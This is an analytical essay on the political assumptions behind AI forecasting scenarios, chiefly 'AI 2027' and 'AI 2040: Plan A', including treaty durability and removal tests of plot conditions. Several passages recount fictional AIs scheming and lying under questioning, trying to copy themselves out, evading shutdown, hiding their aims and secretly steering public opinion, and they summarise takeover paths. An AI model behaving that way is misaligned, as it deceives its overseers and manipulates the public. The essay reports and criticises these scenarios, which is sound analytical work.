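The years before 2033 are a bigger problem. The deal begins in 2029, and stopping work on new models would immediately hurt technology shares. Americans would vote in the 2030 midterms and the 2032 presidential election before anyone received a dividend. An opposition candidate could point to the losses and promise to leave the deal. Supporters would have to defend it by arguing that it had prevented a superintelligence, which voters would never have seen.

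That answer would be especially weak if AI progress had started to slow by itself. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that, in that case, the plan would delay useful inventions "for no reason". Scott Alexander accepts that he is "wrong about everything" if AI will produce only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s. Voters in 2032 would have no reliable way to tell whether AI was headed for that outcome.

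Once the dividend starts, opponents of the slowdown could use it too, because it gives people a reason to support AI but not necessarily to support restrictions on it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that governments in the 2030s would want to limit growth, perhaps to one doubling a year. A candidate could promise to raise that limit and pay a larger dividend, and AI and robotics companies would have a strong reason to fund the campaign.

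Alexander acknowledges that the political will for a slowdown would be hard to find. His answer, which he calls the authors' "excuse", is that voters, politicians and journalists would rely on AI forecasters. Trustworthy systems could convincingly predict which policies would go well and how badly the alternatives might end.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 wins over the public in much the same way, shortly before AI kills everyone. The two stories differ in whether the AI deserves to be believed. Plan A gives people more ways to check, since companies in many countries have comparable AIs and publish how they train them, so an AI forecaster with a hidden agenda would be easier to catch than Agent-5. But voters would need to trust AI advice to keep supporting a deal meant to guard against untrustworthy AI.

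Alexander's long summary of the 2030s mentions an electorate but no elections, opposition parties or lobbies. *Plan A* has more than a dozen supplements, on topics such as verification, economics, computing power and dividing up space. Judging by their titles, none is about Congress or elections, though one sets out the plan's assumptions and another, *Deal Decline*, covers how the agreement might fail.

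According to Friedman, the authors see about a 48 percent chance that the deal will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the annual risk is constant, it is about 6 percent, and the deal has a 49 percent chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040. If Kokotajlo's 18 percent refers only to adoption, the chance that the countries adopt the deal and keep it intact until 2040 is about 9 percent.

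Astral Codex Ten cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a warning about how quickly such deals fail. The United States left it in 2018, after Donald Trump replaced the president who negotiated it. Trump could withdraw without Congress because the Senate had never approved the agreement as a treaty. Plan A would have to survive presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and probably a change of leader in China, where Xi Jinping would be 87 in 2040.

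### Objections and replies

Friedman makes the most detailed criticism of Plan A's politics. He argues that its American president acts as if he ran the whole country, and writes that "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate. A president could sign an executive agreement instead, but the next president could abandon it as easily as Trump abandoned the one with Iran.

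Friedman also thinks the two countries want incompatible terms. China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. If the deal preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. AI 2040: Plan A answers that both countries would prefer a tie to a race that might kill everyone. That works only if their leaders believe in the danger strongly enough to give up an advantage, and Friedman points out that Chinese leaders might understand the argument and still prefer to keep control of their own AI.

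A reader of AI Futures Project's blog suggests that China could sign the deal and secretly keep racing. AI Futures Project replies that a secret project would have less than a 10 percent chance of winning and so wouldn't be worth attempting. The reader answers that China would benefit anyway, because the deal slows the United States. However, China would get that benefit without cheating, which helps explain why it might sign. The benefit to China also gives American senators an obvious argument against the deal.

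The commenter who complained about unstated political assumptions on AI Futures Project's launch post thinks the scenario leaves out the most likely response, a government takeover of the AI companies. The commenter argues that if voters are frightened and dislike these companies, the candidate with the simplest solution should win, and a takeover is the simplest. The commenter also points out that the United States once banned alcohol, a far more drastic step. Kokotajlo would oppose a takeover because, as he told Lawfare, if every leading company is American, a president who nationalised them would control all the most advanced AI. That is a good reason not to recommend a takeover, but it doesn't make candidates less likely to promise one.

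Several people in the forum discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement wanted a more drastic plan. One commenter asked why governments with enough will for Plan A wouldn't destroy the factories that make AI chips. An author replied that they might well have the will for that too, and that it could be as good as Plan A or better, although a secret AI project would then be more dangerous. The commenter expected a market crash and industry protests to be among the main political obstacles to either plan, and guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a crash 30 to 50 percent as large as destroying the chip supply chain would.

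The same commenter imagined how the rules might work in practice. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry that an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time it contacts its Indian counterpart, other companies have copied the method. The president, who is already dealing with a war in the Middle East, would have to threaten a crisis over a slightly worse score on a safety test.

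Kokotajlo partly answers this in his Lawfare interview, where he defends public research. If companies publish everything, outside experts can spot a dangerous method without waiting for an overworked regulator. But somebody still has to order the company to stop. According to another commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has conceded that most of the slowdown in research has to come from regulation. The plan therefore needs political will every time a regulator wants to forbid something profitable, long after the two presidents have signed.

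Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, worries about what happens if a country leaves the deal. His objection, which Frazier relayed on the Lawfare podcast, is that years of building data centres under the deal would create "dry tinder" for a much faster race. Kokotajlo agrees that this is a danger. He estimates that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times faster, so a hundred times as much would make it about ten times faster.

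He replies that either country should be able to destroy the new data centres with built-in switches if the deal fails. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could put its centres in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. This reduces what a country would gain by leaving the deal, but makes the deal harder to win support for at home. Investors would have to finance buildings that a rival could wreck, and Canadians would have to live beside Chinese data centres that might become military targets. Friedman adds that these exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.

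### Scenarios as political acts

*AI 2040: Plan A* is partly an attempt to create the political will that it describes. Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI eventually, and he hopes that ideas like Plan A will already be part of public debate by then, tportal reports, citing the *Washington Post*. Astral Codex Ten makes the same case by citing the economist Milton Friedman's remark that real political change happens only in a crisis and depends on who has a plausible plan ready. AI Futures Project argues for advocating something good and concludes, "If enough people do likewise, it can happen."

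*AI 2027* shows that a scenario can reach people in power. In May 2025, Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the scenario and was worried. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

Vance's answer shows how a scenario written as a warning about an AI race can be used to argue for going faster. In *AI 2027*, China steals an American model and stays two months behind. A reader who believes that part but doubts that AI will turn against its makers could reasonably conclude that the United States should hurry. The interview doesn't show that the scenario gave Vance this view, since many people in Washington already held it.

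Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar complaint about Kokotajlo's work in general. He thinks writing so much about the race with China reinforces a harmful idea, and that it would be better to deny that anyone can win a race to build an AI that nobody can control. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he wanted to start from what policymakers already believe, but he said of Ngo, "maybe he's right". Ngo's approach has a drawback too, because a president who thinks China is the main threat may stop listening to someone who begins by rejecting that premise.

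Kokotajlo told Semafor that the goal of *Plan A* was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he expected to annoy many people with "clumsy framing". He hopes that more politically skilled people will turn it into something inspiring. *Plan A* gives a 48 percent chance that its own plan fails, which supports his account, since a campaigner would have little reason to advertise such odds.

*AI 2027* makes a stronger claim to neutrality. It is "not a recommendation or exhortation", although it is also meant to start a conversation about how to steer towards better futures. A forecaster can honestly want both accuracy and influence, but if the conversation succeeds, it changes the events that the forecast is about.

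In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that a published election forecast can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for how voters will react to it. Suppose a pause has a 10 percent chance if everyone thinks it is impossible, and every 10 points of published probability add 5 points to the real chance, because people work harder for something that looks achievable. The only accurate forecast is 20 percent, since 10 plus half of 20 is 20. Publishing the original 10 percent estimate would make it wrong, because the real chance would rise to 15 percent.

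A scenario writer would find it much harder to account for the forecast's own influence, because readers react in different ways. After reading *AI 2027*, some may campaign for a pause, while others may decide to beat China. The writer would have to guess how many influential readers fall into each group before saying which outcome is most likely. This influence also makes the forecast harder to grade. If the United States races in 2027, the prediction will have come true, but nobody will be able to rule out that *AI 2027* influenced some of the people who chose to race.

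## Do the plots depend on the politics they assume?

The plot of *AI 2040: Plan A* could not happen if its president refused to make a deal with China. It is less obvious how much the race ending of *AI 2027* depends on politics, because its governments mostly decline to act. One way to find out is a removal test, which involves replacing one political condition with the most natural alternative and checking whether the ending still follows.

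In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and a misaligned AI later takes control and kills everyone in 2030. These two claims could fail separately. A political change could delay superintelligence without preventing the takeover.

### Removing one condition at a time

The answers in this table are judgements, based mainly on how people and AIs behave elsewhere in the story.

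| Condition in the race ending | What happens without it | Superintelligence by December 2027? | AI takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president rejects nationalisation in February | Officials run OpenBrain | Probably | Probably |
| Congress passes no binding law | A law limits training or internal use | No, if it applies at once | Perhaps later |
| Rivals' lobbying fails | New rules slow OpenBrain from July | Less likely | Probably, perhaps by another developer's AI |
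| The leak leads to a committee, not a halt | The president orders OpenBrain to stop | Unlikely | Depends on China |
| The committee votes to continue | OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 | No, it arrives in April 2028 | Not in the authors' version |
| The president refuses a treaty | Both countries pause | Only if AI already in use counts | No, if they can enforce the pause |

Nationalising OpenBrain in February would probably change little. *AI 2027* depicts a state-led project in China whose AI is also misaligned. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent suspects that its AI has the same problem as Agent-4 but fears falling further behind, so the Communist Party orders a quick fix that seems good enough to everyone present. American officials in charge of OpenBrain would be under similar pressure.

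If rivals had persuaded the government to slow OpenBrain in July, another developer might have taken its place. In July the rivals' AIs are approaching what OpenBrain had in January, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind. A rule covering every American company would delay superintelligence for longer, but DeepCent could still continue.

The fictional rivals ask for regulation because they are losing, which makes them easy to ignore. By September 2026, real market leaders were also asking to be slowed down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". A president would find it harder to dismiss a company that asks for limits on itself, so lobbying seems less certain to fail than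 it did when *AI 2027* came out.

A law or presidential order that stopped OpenBrain in October would make superintelligence in December very unlikely. The president might not need a new legal power. In August, officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres that show any suspicious activity. By October OpenBrain's safety team has found plenty of it, but the system doesn't appear in the story again before the vote. A halt would still give the United States only about two months before DeepCent caught up, and DeepCent's AI is probably misaligned too.

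In the slowdown ending, where the committee's 6–4 vote is reversed, superintelligence arrives only four months later, but humanity survives because of what OpenBrain does in the meantime. It brings in several dozen outside researchers and cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate. When the researchers question the copies separately, the copies tell contradictory lies. OpenBrain then trains models that reason in readable English, and by January it has one that is aligned. If this had taken a year instead of three months, the same vote could have ended in the same disaster, so the hopeful ending needs a technical success as well as a political one.

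The president refuses a treaty in both endings of *AI 2027*, so the refusal alone doesn't determine the outcome. In the slowdown ending, the American and Chinese governments fail to reach a deal in December 2027, and in February the president chooses a strategy that *AI 2027* calls "We win, they lose". The two governments agree only in July 2028, when both already have superhuman AI, and humanity still survives. A treaty would have mattered more in the race ending, where the American AI is misaligned. But Agent-5 is already running when China makes its offer in November, so the two countries would have had to stop using their existing models as well as ban the training of new ones.

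China's position limits what almost any American decision can achieve. DeepCent was about six months behind in mid-2026 but only two months behind in autumn 2027, partly because Chinese spies stole Agent-2. With a six-month lead, OpenBrain could have spent three months on safety and stayed ahead, and the executives who wanted to continue would have lost their best argument. The plot depends more on the theft than on the rejection of nationalisation or the rivals' failure, although the theft isn't one of the six conditions.

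The October crisis might also never have happened. In a footnote, *AI 2027* calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming. There would then be no memo to leak and nothing for a committee to vote on. Suppose OpenBrain has a 50 percent chance of catching Agent-4, and a committee that sees the evidence has a 40 percent chance of voting to stop. The chance of stopping Agent-4 this way is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. If the committee always voted to stop, the chance would still be only 50 percent.

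### How likely is the whole path?

If each of the six conditions has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. It would be 53 percent if each had a 90 percent chance, and 12 percent if each had a 70 percent chance. For all six to be more likely than not to hold, each would need a chance of about 89 percent. These figures cover only the politics. The path in *AI 2027* also requires AI to advance on schedule and China to steal a model, so its overall probability must be lower.

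The calculation goes wrong if a reader forgets the words "given that the earlier ones held", because several of the conditions share a cause, the president's fear of losing to China. If his committee lets OpenBrain continue in October, he is more likely to refuse a treaty in November. In the extreme case, each condition has an 80 percent chance on its own, but one fact about the president settles all six. The chance that they all hold is then 80 percent, rather than the 26 percent found by multiplying the six separate chances.

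A reader could also give the conditions different probabilities. Suppose the rejection of nationalisation, the lack of a law and the failure of lobbying get 95 percent each. The choice of a committee over a halt gets 80 percent, the vote to continue 60 percent and the refusal of a treaty 90 percent. Multiplied together, these give about 37 percent. The close vote to continue lowers the result most.

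Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, made a well-known mistake with this kind of calculation. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, or about a 2 percent chance of surviving all six. Trump won. That alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but Silver later conceded that he had acted like a pundit. Trump's chances at the later stages should have been higher, because a candidate who has survived three stages has probably shown strengths that will help him survive the fourth.

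The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". He also warns that a list of stages can leave out other ways of reaching the same result. This matters for *AI 2027* because a low probability for its path puts no upper limit on the probability of an AI takeover. The chance of a takeover has two parts:

P(takeover) = P(path) × P(takeover | path) + P(other paths) × P(takeover | other paths)

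Suppose the published path has a 26 percent chance and leads to a takeover 80 percent of the time, while all other paths together lead to one 40 percent of the time. The total chance of a takeover is 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.4, or about 50 percent, and more than half of that comes from paths the AI Futures Project hasn't written about. If a critic proved the published path impossible, the total would fall only to 40 percent. If the other paths instead led to a takeover 5 percent of the time, the total would be about 24 percent, and most of it would come from the published path. A reader therefore can't tell how worried to be from the six conditions alone, because she also needs to estimate how likely a takeover is on the other paths.

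*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes one such path. Society gives AI systems goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or reported feelings of safety, and the systems become very good at improving the measurements without improving what people care about. People notice and respond with reforms and new restrictions, which work for a while, but countries that really slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Humans gradually lose control despite the political response, and the story involves no leading company, leaked memo or decisive vote. Several of the six conditions could therefore fail and a disaster could still follow.

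### Similar capabilities, different politics

If AI's capabilities directly determined the politics in a scenario, scenarios with the same capabilities would have similar politics. GO-Science's five narratives for 2030 allow a rough check, because the team scored each one from 1 to 5 on several measures and often reused almost the same description of what AI can do.

| Narrative | Capability | Job displacement | Public reaction |
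|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | Considerable opposition, with populist parties campaigning against AI |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | Mixed |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 2 | Fairly high trust |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Large protests, with AI as the decisive political issue |
| Take-Off | 5 | 5 | Strong hostility among part of the population, and mass protests |

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI but opposite politics, which the narratives explain mainly by what happens to workers. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment is stable and public services improve. In Transformation Economy, only half of those who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, and most of the profits go abroad. *AI 2027* also makes jobs the main grievance. Predicting a backlash therefore requires a forecast of the labour market as well as of AI capabilities.

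Slow Burn and Open Frontier don't follow that pattern. Far more people lose their jobs in Open Frontier than in Slow Burn, and security is much worse, with rogue AI systems causing service outages and evading attempts to shut them down. Yet public opinion is only mixed in Open Frontier, while Slow Burn has considerable opposition. The most likely explanation is that opposition in Slow Burn deters some organisations from using AI, which presumably protects some jobs. A scenario that treats public anger only as a reaction to job losses would miss this effect.

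*Take-Off* is the narrative most like *AI 2027*, down to a leaked memo suggesting that the leading AI tried to copy itself to an outside server. This type of leak brings subpoenas and a government committee in *AI 2027*, but it achieves almost nothing in *Take-Off*, where people in charge dismiss the concerns because they are racing China and the AI is good at hiding its aims. The two are so similar that *Take-Off* is probably not an independent forecast, but it evidently doesn't treat the political reaction as an essential part of the plot.

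GO-Science chose these differences to give officials a varied set of futures, so the table shows what its experts found coherent, not how a real public would behave. GO-Science acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on the use of AI, particularly if distrust led to government intervention.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, considered 25 factors for its scenarios and kept nine. It left out public backlash, which it defined as more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. CFG treated backlash as an "upstream" factor because it would act through other things, such as whether companies keep building larger models and whether countries sign a treaty. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same influence twice, but it means the nine factors don't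 explain what would bring about the treaty.

The Centre for Future Generations treated each of the nine factors as either true or false, which gives 512 possible combinations, and then discarded those it found implausible or irrelevant. One rule excluded any combination with an intense AI arms race between the United States and China unless AI had sped up its own research at least threefold. The Centre reasoned that AI would otherwise not become a high enough national security priority. This rule made politics depend on capability before anyone had written a storyline.

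In The Plateau, a storyline in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), progress slows and the leading company bets on one last enormous training run in 2027. In the ending called A Bright Winter, the run disappoints and AI shares crash. People have time to adapt, there is no public revolt, and by 2029 most people see AI as just another tool.

In the other ending, Decentralised Mayhem, the training run succeeds and a second company releases a similar model that anyone can download. In December 2027 a group of researchers removes the downloadable model's safeguards. Hackers use the altered versions against shops, delivery networks and local governments. People turn against the whole AI industry, including companies that never released a dangerous model, and protests break out in major capitals. By mid-2028 the United States, the EU and China have passed matching laws against publishing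 models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

These two endings can't isolate the effect of politics, because AI is more capable in one than in the other. But Decentralised Mayhem does give the backlash a different cause. In *AI 2027*, people are furious about a danger they read about in a newspaper. In Özcan and colleagues' scenario, they react to attacks that have already disrupted their lives, which seems more likely to keep them angry for months. Their anger comes too late to undo the damage, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

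The two stories also make opposite assumptions about legislatures. In *AI 2027*, Congress passes no law restraining OpenBrain, while in Decentralised Mayhem three rival powers agree on the same ban within about six months of the first attacks. The second assumption is harder to believe, because the EU's AI Act took far longer and didn't have to match Chinese law. However, a ban on publishing models would be much simpler than the AI Act, and closed-model companies would gain from it.

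The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* warns that many people underestimate how much society may resist AI. Yet in Big AI, another of its storylines, public scepticism fades by 2026 because people depend on their AI assistants. In a real poll in October 2026, most Americans still called AI bad for society. People can depend on a product and still resent it, as many do with social media.

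### The charge of narrative convenience

Semafor's columnist complained that the plot of *Plan A* is convenient, meaning that events happen because the story needs them. In *AI 2027*, the timing is suspicious. OpenBrain catches Agent-4 in September, and in October the memo leaks, the government sets up its committee and the committee votes. The vote comes when there is more to fear than there was a few months earlier, but a few months before Agent-5 would have been too powerful to stop. The evidence is also just strong enough to divide the committee almost equally.

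A well-connected plot can make unlikely events seem more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. But the typical estimate was 0.47 percent for both events and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone, because the invasion gave forecasters a reason to expect the suspension.

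The leaked memo may have the same effect on readers. A government seat on OpenBrain's committee sounds more likely when a scandal leads to it, even though the scandal is one more thing that has to happen. A scandal could lead to tighter control, but a reader should estimate the chance of the scandal before asking what would follow from it.

Scholars of AI narratives give another reason for caution. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019) and identified four pairs of hopes and fears. One pair is the hope of using AI to dominate others and the fear that AI will rise up against its makers. The endings of *AI 2027* fit this pair, because a small American group comes to dominate the world in one and the AI rises up in the other. There may be good reasons for both endings, but readers who already know such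 stories may accept them too easily.

The plot omits less dramatic outcomes. The committee could have allowed Agent-4 to do routine coding but not alignment research, or a judge could have suspended the vote while the president dealt with a war. After the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, the United States adopted only half-measures. A plot with one decisive vote leaves little room for a government that acts repeatedly in small steps.

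The best reply to the charge is that a concrete story has to choose one version of events. *AI 2027* argues in an appendix that it would have been much less valuable if it had only claimed that a superhuman AI would find some way to win. It compares predicting such an AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It also says that its writers aren't particularly attached to this scenario, explored many other branches while writing it, and would love critics to publish their own.

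AI Futures Project partly followed its own advice in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later variant that gives OpenBrain two close American rivals. A commenter on the forum LessWrong praised the group for exploring two assumptions, one about Agent-4's resistance and the other about the American government acting competently. Government competence is a large assumption, and a forecast of computing power provides no evidence for it.

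This defence justifies choosing some date for the leak, but not choosing one that leaves time for exactly one decision. The unpublished branches would help more if readers knew how they ended. For example, if the government had halted OpenBrain in a third of the drafts, that would be a useful but subjective sign of how much the authors doubted the published version.

*AI 2027* considers it plausible that AI progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story, so the 60 days between the leak and superintelligence could be anywhere from 12 to 300. Congress took less than 300 days to pass the Sarbanes–Oxley Act after Enron's collapse, but more than 12 to pass the Covid relief package. The claim that Congress is too slow is therefore no more certain than the pace of AI, and the story presents the politics at only one pace.

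### When the backlash itself is convenient

The massive public backlash in *AI 2027* may also be exaggerated. The real incidents of 2026 shifted answers to the repeated poll questions by no more than 3 points, though the leak in the scenario is more alarming than those incidents. The race ending would still work with a weaker reaction, because OpenBrain's leaders were already reluctant to pause before the public knew anything and would probably have continued without a committee.

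The slowdown ending depends much more on public anger, because public pressure helps decide the committee's vote. If the scenario overstates the backlash, it also makes the future look safer than it is, because the pressure that saves humanity in the story might not exist.

Politics in that ending also becomes easier at the point where the plot depends on it. In March 2028 OpenBrain's net approval is about −20, most people want AI to stop, and the vice president is trailing badly in the presidential race. He campaigns on having kept OpenBrain from building dangerous superintelligence. OpenBrain builds a superintelligence in April, and in May it releases a smaller version with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment towards AI. After the treaty in July, the vice president's poll numbers rise sharply. He leads by five points in September and wins easily in November.

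The removal test has a different result for this change of mood than for the October backlash. If voters had stayed angry, the vice president would probably have lost, but humanity would still have survived because OpenBrain's AI was already aligned by then. His opponent wants Congress to control the AI instead of the unelected committee. The voters would therefore have been choosing who controlled superintelligence, while the most capable campaigner in the country secretly worked to make them like it.
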